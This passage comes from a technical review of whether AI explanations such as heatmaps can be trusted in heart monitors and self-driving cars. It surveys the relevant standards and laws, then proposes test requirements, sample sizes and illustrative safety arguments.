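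The reply is a reasonable argument for running another trial, but it doesn't justify assuming that an untested display works, since people could use it to excuse any disappointing result.

### From simulated tasks to continuous monitoring

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated tasks. Jabbour's participants answered a web survey about written cases, with no patient waiting. Nicolson's sonographers estimated age by eye from single images, a task they had not trained for, so they may have been more willing than usual to defer to the model. Adebayo's participants judged a dog-breed classifier, and the paper says its findings may not extend to time series such as an ECG.

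Errors could be either easier or harder to catch on a ward or in a clinic than in these experiments. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from a biased model, whereas a doctor using a monitor that is usually right has less reason to be suspicious and fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like. But she can also order another ECG, ask a colleague and find out weeks later whether the alert was correct, which the survey participants couldn't do. The size of the effects probably won't carry over to continuous monitoring. It seems much more likely that the general finding will, which is that people can look at a revealing explanation and still accept a wrong output.

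The sleep experiment is the closest to reading recordings from a patch, but its practitioners went through the recordings themselves, so they could add an arousal that the software had missed. A cardiologist with a week of patch data usually reviews only the stretches that the software flagged. If the software misses an episode of AF, it produces no alert and no heatmap, so even a perfect explanation of every alert would not help her find the episode.

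## What current standards and laws ask for

Makers of heart monitors and self-driving cars have to satisfy regulators and customers, and they usually do so by following published standards. Most of these standards and the laws that apply require information about a system as a whole, and hardly any require an explanation of a single output.

### Information about a system and reasons for an output

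ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), defines transparency and explainability. Transparency means that the people concerned receive appropriate information about a system, such as its performance, limitations and data sources. Explainability means that a particular audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. A leaflet listing a health monitor's error rates makes the monitor more transparent, but a doctor cannot learn from it why the monitor raised a particular alert.

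TS 6254 also distinguishes between a rationale and a justification. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, while a justification is information that would be enough to choose the same decision, whatever the system actually used. For example, missing P waves could justify an AF alert even if the network had responded only to the rhythm. Only a rationale has to be faithful, but both count as explanations under this definition, so a company can promise explanations in line with TS 6254 without promising faithful ones.

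The specification does define a related quality, behavioural accuracy, as how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. This resembles the local fidelity that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted from LIME. Rudin's COMPAS example shows why behavioural accuracy is weaker than faithfulness.

The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 has clauses on evaluating the software that produces explanations, and an annex on dangers such as confirmation bias and over-interpretation. The published edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) could help regulators and auditors judge whether explanations are sufficient. But it is only guidance, so companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

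ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, includes transparency and explainability among the factors that affect risk, along with the level of automation and hardware problems. An engineer who follows it has to consider how opaque a network is, but doesn't have to explain the network's outputs.

### Standards for vehicles

| Document | What it covers | Does it bind? | What it requires |
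|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction | No | Neither explanations nor information for users about an AI model |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from systems that work as built but perform inadequately | No | No explanations, but an analysis of the conditions that trigger failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in series-production road vehicles | No | Evidence for a safety argument, with explainability as one property to consider |
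| UL 4600 (first issued 2020) | Autonomous products as a whole | No | A safety case, which may or may not include explanations |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Vehicles that perform the whole driving task | Yes, in countries that apply them | A safety case, monitoring and recorded data |

The first four are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a manufacturer that ignored them would probably struggle to defend itself after a crash.

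ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a damaged cable that cuts off the camera. If the camera and computer work correctly but the detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. Glare would then be a triggering condition, which engineers have to identify. They can use a heatmap in that search, but they can also sort the missed pedestrians by lighting.

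ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It instead sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

Explainability appears in ISO/PAS 8800 mainly in the annexes. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Annex D includes it among the safety-related properties. In ISO's final draft, Annex G, which covers development measures, also has short sections on saliency maps and interpretable latent features. Both annexes are informative, so they contain advice but no requirements.

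A developer can still turn that advice into an obligation. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving a project's safety requirements partly from the safety properties of AI. A company that chose explainability as one of these properties could write a requirement for it and would then have to meet it, but a company can follow the document without choosing explainability.

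People sometimes cite ISO/PAS 8800 for more than it seems to contain. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams Toward SOTIF-Compliant Perception* (2026) presents a correlation score for checking a sensor's data, and claims that it satisfies the "explainability requirements" of section 6.3. In ISO's contents list, section 6.3 is about matching levels of abstraction between several standards. The score may well be easy to understand, but the cited section doesn't appear to include an explainability requirement.

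### What a tick in a table can hide

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare nine standards and laws. Their table records whether each covers five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. (Plausibility here concerns the detector's outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.)

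The table lists all five for UL 4600 but leaves explainability blank for ISO/PAS 8800. The blank is almost certainly a mistake, because Pavlitska and colleagues write in the text that ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses a lack of explainability, which agrees with the document's annexes. The table also dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, but ISO published it in December 2024, the year given in the paper's reference list.

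The tick for UL 4600 is harder to assess. According to the text, that standard identifies adversarial vulnerability and non-determinism and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, but none of these amounts to explaining an output. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does associate UL 4600 with "behavioral explainability", but in a discussion of whether a car behaves predictably. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as technology neutral, so it is unlikely to require heatmaps.

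Even a corrected table would not show whether a document requires explainability or only mentions it. ISO/PAS 8800 should get a tick for mentioning explainability, but a manufacturer could follow the document without producing any attributions.

Pavlitska and colleagues also show how a company's own analysis could lead it to require explanations. They applied the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to a perception network and treated poor explainability as a hazard, because engineers who cannot debug a network may overlook the ways it fails. The resulting safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. In a parallel security analysis, they rated the risk as medium and proposed explanation methods and logging. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, so another team could rate the same hazard lower and set no such goal.

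### Whether a heatmap is the right kind of evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ask whether attributions could satisfy the vehicle standards even if perfectly accurate. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition leads to an error in an AI component, and the error spreads through the system. SHAP returns a ranked list of features, which doesn't contain such a chain, however accurate the scores are.

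One paper derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a guide to safety arguments for machine learning, and scored six kinds of explanation on whether their type of output could meet each criterion. SHAP satisfied four criteria, partly satisfied six and failed nine. Grad-CAM satisfied two and failed 14. Structural causal models, which use arrows and equations to show how each variable affects the next, failed none.

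At each stage of development, a method received two points for each criterion it satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of $(8-3)/8 = 62.5\%$. The gap was 50% for both investigating incidents and managing data. The causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages.

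The result depends on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal" in a strict statistical sense, as what would happen if somebody intervened to change a variable. They accept that other readings would favour causal models less. An engineer could also argue that LIME and SHAP intervene on the network whenever they change its input and rerun it. That argument has some merit for explaining what the network responds to, but not for explaining how a low pedestrian score leads to a car failing to brake.

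A method can also produce the right type of output with the wrong content. For example, a causal diagram would keep its full score even if all its arrows pointed the wrong way. In a trial on 1,996 driving clips, researchers altered the images in seven ways, including adding fog, rain and brightness. Their fitted causal model found a path from only three of the seven alterations to a change in the car's planned route. They correctly diagnosed the alteration from later signals about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one. These results are decent evidence that a ranking alone cannot fill the gap in a safety argument, but they don't show that causal models currently can.

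### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposal, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. A system must also drive at least as well as a competent human and store safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

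As summarized, these duties require evidence and information, but none requires a manufacturer to explain a particular detection. A manufacturer could still include heatmaps in its safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts described them as relying more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. An authority would therefore have to judge for itself whether to accept any heatmaps as evidence.

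The data requirement may be the most useful part of the rules for explanations, because it could preserve what an investigator needs to compute attributions after a crash. But a general duty to store safety-relevant data doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer keeps camera frames or the exact version of the network.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, whereas a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The two dates probably refer to different instruments, because the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a regulation enters into force unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025), which fits the January date. Under the 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined, a global regulation binds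 manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law. A manufacturer in October 2026 therefore knows what duties are coming, but in many countries they don't bind it yet.

### Standards for medical devices

ISO 14971 is the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and IEC 62304 covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. Neither standard requires an explanation of an output. They are formally voluntary, but regulators widely accept them as evidence that a manufacturer has met its legal duties.

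Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates their risks, reduces those risks and checks what remains. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a heart monitor displays heatmaps, a doctor could dismiss a correct alert because of one, and the manufacturer should analyse that hazard. A manufacturer that relies on heatmaps to reduce the risk of false alerts has to verify that they do so, which the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests would be hard. ISO 14971 also ranks safety information below safer design and protective measures, and a heatmap is a form of information.

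IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires more documentation and testing for the higher classes. If the software that draws heatmaps is part of the device, the manufacturer has to specify and test it like any other part. But testing the software against its specification might only confirm that it computes Integrated Gradients correctly, not that Integrated Gradients describes the device's network well. The standard also requires manufacturers to control software versions, which should help an investigator identify the version that raised an alert.

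US law is more specific about pulse-based AF apps. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180042)*, its decision on Apple's notification feature, created a device category with binding conditions. The maker must test the detection algorithm clinically, document its inputs and outputs, and show that users can correctly interpret the result and understand when to seek medical care. The labelling must describe what the device measures, when it may perform poorly and how it did in clinical tests. All of this information is about the device, and the only test involving users is whether they understand the notification.

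The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, published as a draft in January 2025, takes a similar approach. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data, its performance and its limitations, and it offers a "model card" as one way to do this. FDA guidance is not legally binding, though a company that departs from it should expect questions. The agency's 2024 transparency principles, written with the Canadian and British regulators, treat explainability, or how well somebody can explain a device's logic to a person, as one part of transparency. They call for information about that logic when it is available, so they allow for a device whose logic nobody can explain.

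### Software whose basis a doctor can review

US law does contain one test that resembles a demand for explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
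- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program could qualify if it reads a patient's age, blood pressure and history of stroke from a record and applies a published rule for prescribing anticoagulants. A doctor can look up the rule and repeat the calculation.

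An AF monitor fails the first condition because an ECG or a pulse recording is a signal from a signal acquisition system. Neither a perfect explanation nor a fully readable model, such as Chen and colleagues' waveform templates, would change this. A notification sent to the wearer also fails the third condition because she isn't acting as a health care professional. The chest X-ray models in Jabbour's experiment would also fail the first condition because they analyse medical images.

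The FDA finalized its guidance on the exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient. It does not ask for attribution scores or a measure of faithfulness. Software that fails the condition isn't illegal, but it remains a medical device, and the FDA regulates it according to its risk.

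The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to make software reviewable when it works from records and guidelines, but not when it analyzes a heart monitor's raw signal, even though that signal is much harder for a doctor to check by hand.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Three of its articles often come up in discussions of explanation, but they differ in scope. The table shows which people and products each article covers under the Act as adopted.

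| Article | Main duty | AF monitor sold as a medical device | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output | Applies if the device needs outside assessment | Does not apply directly |
| 14 | The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it | Applies if the device needs outside assessment | Does not apply directly |
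| 86 | The deployer must explain a decision to the person it significantly affects | Does not normally apply | Does not apply |

Article 13 mainly requires that a high-risk system come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A manufacturer whose device lacks this ability has nothing to describe there, but must still make the output interpretable in some way. A clear notification with error rates might be enough.

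Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, so a heatmap could help a manufacturer comply. But there is evidence that heatmaps can fail to reduce overreliance, and may even increase it, so adding one doesn't prove that the overseers can do any of these things.

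Both articles are written for deployers, and the Act's definition of that term excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who buys a watch and wears it at home is therefore not a deployer, unlike a hospital that hands out patches, and cannot use Article 13 to demand the reasons for an alert.

Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. It lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public services. Medical devices and cars are high-risk because they fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 86 would cover an AF monitor only if someone also used it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

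The cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen, described earlier, might qualify, because Annex III includes software that classifies emergency calls. If a dispatcher relied on such software and sent no ambulance, the patient could probably ask the call centre how the software had affected the decision. The call centre might answer only that the software had raised no alarm and that the dispatcher had judged the call less urgent. It would not have to provide attribution scores.

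Cars are listed in Section B of Annex I, so nearly all of the Act's requirements do not apply to them. Instead, the European Commission must take requirements like those in Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes future rules for approving vehicles. The Act can therefore mandate transparency and human oversight for autonomous driving only through vehicle rules, and Pavlitska and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as mandating both.

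None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

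The position of medical devices could change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of the medical device laws. If the proposal is adopted, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to an AF monitor only indirectly, as they do to a car. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 should first check the proposal's status.

### Thresholds and compressed networks

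The AI Act, the US exemption, and the criteria that Priyadershi and colleagues drew from the vehicle standards set no numerical threshold for faithfulness or stability. TS 6254's definition of behavioural accuracy gives no minimum value. A manufacturer that wants to claim its explanations are good enough therefore has to choose both the test and the passing score.

This is partly normal, since safety standards often leave each project to set its own numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives example targets for a traffic-sign detector. The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames when they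 are within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Its mean average precision, a combined score for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, must be at least 0.90.

Engineers can derive these targets from the need for the car to stop in time. Deriving a target for a heatmap is much harder, because nobody knows how many missed stop signs correspond to a deletion area of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The requirements in Hawkins's example all concern the detector's performance and its data. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence that gives confidence that there are no unintended functions. A developer could offer heatmaps as part of that evidence, but tests with edited images would serve the same purpose.

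ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing compression. According to Hawkins, developers must identify how the environment in which they built the model differs from the one in which it will run, and assess how those differences could affect the safety requirements. ISO's draft has advisory sections on optimizing a network's parameters, training a small network to imitate a large one, and analysing the differences. A developer who compresses a pedestrian detector to INT8 therefore has to consider how this affects safety.

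But that duty covers explanations only if one of the safety requirements does. If all of them concern detection, a quantized detector that still meets its targets would pass, even if its heatmaps had changed as much as EfficientNet-B0's did. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for regular re-evaluation of the safety argument. If that argument cited the original network's heatmaps, a careful assessor should ask for new ones then, although no clause requires explanations to be retested.

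Medical rules leave a similar gap. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to assess changes to their software and repeat the affected tests. The FDA can authorize some changes to an AI model in advance, under a plan that describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and how it could affect safety and effectiveness. Quantizing the network in a heart monitor could count as such a change. The manufacturer would have to show that the monitor still detects AF well enough, but it could leave the heatmaps untested unless it had made claims about them.

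## What a reliability standard for explanations would have to require

Existing standards and laws mostly let manufacturers decide how to test a heatmap and what score it must reach. A reliability standard would have to govern those decisions, but it needn't require heatmaps. It would apply only when a manufacturer shows a heatmap to a doctor or cites one in a safety case.

### Starting from the use

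*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) proposes a reusable outline for this part of a safety case. The main claim is that a model is interpretable enough for its intended context. To support this claim, the manufacturer shows that it chose a suitable explanation method, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format. For example, a diagnostic tool may need to provide an explanation for every diagnosis, while a vehicle's decisions may need to be explained only after an incident. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* adds that one project may need to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another cannot permit an accident and needs to predict what the model will do.

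Different uses of explanations require different evidence of reliability. A cardiologist acts on one heatmap and usually has no way to check it, so nearly every heatmap has to be right. An engineer looking for shortcuts in a pedestrian detector tests each one the heatmaps suggest, so false leads matter less to her than shortcuts the heatmaps miss. The same method could be good enough for her and far too unreliable for the cardiologist.

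The claim also has to specify which part of the system the explanation covers. Ward and Habli apply their outline to DeepMind's software for eye disease, in which one network divides a scan into types of tissue and another makes a diagnosis from the resulting tissue map. They consider the map a faithful explanation of the system's logic because the diagnosis depends on it. Both networks are still opaque, though, so the manufacturer could fairly claim that clinicians can see the map, but not that they can see why the first network labelled a patch of tissue as diseased.

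### What published assurance methods provide

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage procedure for building a safety case. Developers define the network's role in the larger system, write safety requirements for the network, prepare data, train the network, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they complete an outline argument and attach their evidence.

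Much of the work is making requirements measurable. In one of the guide's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must detect pedestrians on or near the crossing and identify their positions correctly. This becomes a requirement that the network draw boxes at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and notes that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

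AMLAS contains little about explanations. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS's safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. Interpretability comes up in an advisory note, which suggests asking experts to evaluate explanations. In the accompanying example, clinicians would see the tissue maps from the eye software without the diagnoses, to check that they can interpret the maps. This would not test whether the maps are faithful. Still, a manufacturer could write its own safety requirement for explanations, and would then have to verify it under AMLAS like any other.

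SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on AI in critical embedded systems, addresses the wider development process. According to BSC, the Barcelona supercomputing centre that coordinates it, the project began in October 2022 and has case studies in cars, trains and space. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the underlying problem is that deep learning software is opaque and partly random, while safety rules are written for predictable software with pass/fail tests.

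SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) adds steps for AI to conventional functional safety management. A project webinar listed by HiPEAC covers how to include explanation methods in development and deployment. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that the partners have released a demonstration of their software platform. The project also works on configuring hardware so that software behaves more predictably, which would help an investigator reproduce an old alert.

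An explanation method cannot replace the rest of this process. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, rated LIME against four activities that developers of safety-related software must carry out. They judged that it could partly support one, checking software by examining its internal workings, but not the other three: specifying requirements, keeping the design consistent with them, and managing process quality.

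### Eight requirements

None of these proposals covers everything a standard for explanations would need. The table combines them with work from earlier sections, and its last column marks synthesis that goes beyond the published proposals.

| Requirement | Published basis | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State who will use the explanation, when, and what it claims about the model | Ward and Habli | The claim must be specific enough for a test to refute it |
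| 2. Test faithfulness | Removal tests, with random scores as a control | Add a fixed template and a deliberately faulty model as controls |
| 3. Test stability | Sengupta and colleagues | Count a changed explanation as a failure only if the output and the relevant evidence stayed the same |
| 4. Test the compressed model as installed | Hawkins and colleagues, for predictions | Apply the same rule to explanations |
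| 5. Measure whether users catch errors | Trials with right and wrong outputs | Add a placebo heatmap, and make the result a condition of showing the real one |
| 6. Set limits on operating conditions | Shakhovska and colleagues | Express the limits in terms that a device can check |
| 7. Withhold the explanation outside those limits | Shakhovska and colleagues, for whole outputs | Hide the heatmap but still send the alert |
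| 8. Retest after every update | Hawkins and colleagues; Morikawa and Matsubara | Retest explanations even if accuracy has not changed |

The controls in requirements 2 and 3 are there to expose tests that are too easy. Random scores should fail both tests. A constant explanation passes any stability test, so it has to fail the faithfulness test.

A more demanding control for an ECG is a template that always highlights where a P wave should be. It looks sensible to a cardiologist and changes little from beat to beat. If the network uses P waves, the template may pass a faithfulness test, although it contains no information about the network. To tell a real explanation from the template, the tester can train a copy of the monitor to rely on electrical interference. A good explanation method should highlight the interference in the copy, while the template will keep marking P waves. For a pedestrian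 detector, the equivalent template highlights the area inside the person's outline.

Requirement 4 has a precedent in AMLAS, under which developers must show that the test platform represents the one on which the network will run. A manufacturer that installs an INT8 network should therefore test heatmaps computed from that network by the software that will produce them for users.

The user study needs a placebo too. One group of doctors could see the alert and the ECG, another could also see the real heatmap, and a third could see the template instead. If the template helps as much as the real heatmap, the benefit comes from directing doctors to a sensible place, and the manufacturer could get it without explaining the network. The study also needs many wrong alerts. It needs roughly 93 independent judgements of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%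 in the share that doctors reject.

Retraining is the clearest reason for requirement 8. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because they cannot trace its effects to particular parts of the model. AMLAS likewise requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

### The competence envelope

Requirement 6 has a formal counterpart in Shakhovska and colleagues' competence envelope, the set of operating conditions under which a model's predictions and explanations both meet fixed limits. Their argument for checking both starts from the separation theorem, under which two models can pass the same prediction tests and still rely on different things.

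Let $\omega$ be an operating condition, described by how far the data have changed since training, how much training data the model had, whether anybody has tampered with the data, and how limited the hardware is. Let $C(\omega)$ be conformal coverage (how often the proposed labels include the right one). Let $S(\omega)$ be the distance between the model's attribution profile $\varphi$ and a trusted reference profile $\varphi_0$. The limits used in the experiments give

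$$K = \{\omega : C(\omega) \ge 0.88 \ \text{ and } \ S(\omega) \le 0.20\}, \qquad S = 1 - \cos(\varphi, \varphi_0)$$

The main experiment trained models for the Telegram forwarding task on posts from January, then tested them on posts from each month up to May. The table gives five of the 25 combinations of training size and month.

| Training posts | Month tested | Coverage | Explanation distance | Inside the envelope? |
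|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 0.953 | 0.128 | Yes |
| 300 | January | 0.906 | 0.330 | No, because of the explanation |
| 2,400 | February | 0.890 | 0.180 | Yes |
| 4,000 | May | 0.810 | 0.128 | No, because of coverage |
| 300 | May | 0.843 | 0.330 | No, because of both |

Coverage failed as the posts changed over time, and explanation stability failed when training data were scarce. Only four of the 25 combinations met both limits. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that neither check can replace the other.

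The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than the table suggests. The explanation distance could not change with newer posts because the model had stayed the same. Coverage did not reveal the problem with the model trained on 300 posts, but an ordinary accuracy test would have, since that model's accuracy in January was 0.724, compared with 0.867 for the model trained on 4,000 posts.

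The compression experiment has a similar problem. Shakhovska and colleagues removed the 70% of weights closest to zero from a model trained on 2,400 posts and tested it on posts from March. The explanation distance was 0.26, above its limit, while coverage was 0.88, just within its limit. They infer that compression damages explanations before it damages predictions. But their supplementary table gives a coverage of 0.872 for an uncompressed model with the same training size and test month, so that model had already failed the coverage check. The experiment is decent evidence that compression changed the explanation, but it doesn't establish which check failed first.

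Most of the data are text, from Telegram, Reddit and eight standard collections of news, reviews and tweets. The exceptions include a table of breast cancer measurements and video clips of people speaking. None of the experiments used ECGs or pedestrian detection, and the method would need some adaptation for either. A word keeps roughly the same meaning in every post, so a single attribution profile can cover a whole vocabulary. But the 500th sample of an ECG might fall on a P wave in one recording and between beats in the next, so a tester would have to align the beats before averaging.

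The limit of 0.20 may also be too strict for deep networks. When Shakhovska and colleagues adapted a small language model to the Telegram task, its explanation distance stayed at or above 0.20 however much training data they used, and it varied a lot between runs. A standard could reasonably adopt a joint limit, but it would need new numbers for each use.

They also tested a rule for withholding outputs. When the system answered only the 70% of inputs it rated least risky, its error rate dropped from 29% to 23% for the Telegram posts and from 32% to 27% for the Reddit posts. But a heart monitor shouldn't suppress an alert merely because it can't explain it. It could send the alert with the plain ECG and a note that no reliable heatmap is available. Doctors might then take the missing heatmap as a sign that the alert is false, so the user study has to include some alerts without heatmaps.

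### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to claim that at most 1% of its explanations fail a test. The $3/n$ rule for detectors gives a rough number of cases. For an exact one at 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases at the maximum failure rate $p$ must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 299 cases without a failure, and for $p = 0.001$ it gives 2,995.

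To show with 95% confidence that a method fails in at most 1% of cases, a tester needs 473 cases if she allows one failure and 628 if she allows two. She has to choose how many to allow before she starts. If she begins with 299 cases, sees a failure and then adds 174 more, she has given the method a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The smallest test is also risky for the manufacturer, because it can reject a method whose failure rate is within the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows a few failures would pass more of the methods that are within the limit.

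The cases have to be independent, so 299 overlapping windows from one patient are not enough. The tester could take one randomly chosen alert from each of 299 patients, or one pedestrian from each of 299 separate drives. The result applies only to the mix of conditions she sampled. To claim a 1% limit separately for daylight, dusk, night and rain, each at 95% confidence, she would need 299 cases of each, or 1,196.

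### A safety argument for the heart monitor

Suppose a patch records an ECG, and an INT8 network on the patch checks 30-second windows for atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist reviews the alerts a week later. The software divides each window into ten three-second pieces and marks up to three of them as the cause of the alert.

This claim is easy to test. The tester replaces the marked pieces with normal rhythm from the same patient, joining the pieces between beats to avoid artificial gaps. The alert should disappear. She then restores the marked pieces and replaces the same number of unmarked ones, and the alert should remain. A heatmap passes only if both results occur.

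If AF fills the whole window, no three pieces will pass, because the rest of the window still shows AF. The software should then show the ECG without a heatmap. AF often lasts longer than 30 seconds, so this would apply to many correct alerts. The heatmap would be most useful for short episodes and for false alerts caused by a few seconds of noise, which a cardiologist could recognize once she knew where to look.

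The safety argument might then look like this. The design and the numbers are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The marked pieces triggered the alert | The replacement test on one alert from each of 408 patients, using the installed network | One failure |
| The marks stay in place when nothing relevant changes | The same alerts with slight electrode noise, and with the window shifted by one second | One case in which the marks move but the output does not |
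| The software hides the heatmap outside its limits | 408 recordings with heavy movement or a loose electrode throughout | One displayed heatmap |
| Cardiologists reject more false alerts and no fewer true ones are accepted | A randomized study with real heatmaps, template heatmaps and none | No benefit over the template, or more true alerts dismissed |
| These results apply to the version in use | A record of the network version with each alert, and new tests before each update | A missing record or a skipped test |

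The table has 408 cases instead of 299 because three of the claims depend on tests without failures. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a method that fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three results is wrong could be as high as 15%. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted 5% among the tests. Allowing each test a third of it requires 408 cases.

The software could also run the replacement test on every new alert and hide any heatmap that fails. The test needs only two extra runs of the network, so it would use almost no energy. But every displayed heatmap would already have passed that test, so the 408-patient study would have to use a different replacement signal, such as normal rhythm from another part of the week.

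If the heatmap fails the user study, the manufacturer should remove it even if it is perfectly faithful. No result in the table can justify the alerts themselves, which need a separate argument based on how often the monitor detects AF and how often it raises false alarms.

### A safety argument for the pedestrian detector

Here the heatmaps are for engineers, who want to show that the detector responds to people and not to painted crossings. Drivers don't see the heatmaps, so testing them on drivers is unnecessary. The heatmaps only have to help engineers decide what to investigate, and most of the evidence comes from edited video.

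The engineers take 299 drives in which the detector found a person on a crossing, replace the crossing with plain asphalt, and run the installed detector again. AMLAS gives the example of a system that decides whether a pedestrian is present from the majority of several consecutive frames. The engineers could therefore count a failure when the system loses the person for long enough to delay braking. If this happens in none of the 299 drives, they can claim with 95% confidence that removing the crossing would cause such a failure in at most 1% of similar encounters.

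Testers also have to check that the editing itself doesn't change the detector's behavior. If they erase a crossing and paint an identical one in its place, the detector should behave as it did on the original video. If it doesn't, a failure in the main test might be due to the editing software.

This supports a claim about crossings only. The detector might rely on something else, such as shadows or traffic lights, and the engineers use heatmaps to look for such cues. To test how well this search works, a separate team could train 20 faulty copies of the detector, each with a different planted shortcut, and ask the engineers to find the shortcuts without being told what they are. Finding 18 of the 20 would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the engineers find more than about 72% of shortcuts like these. Natural shortcuts may be harder to find. The safety case should therefore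 not claim that the detector has no other shortcuts, and it still needs field tests with results for each kind of road, weather and lighting.

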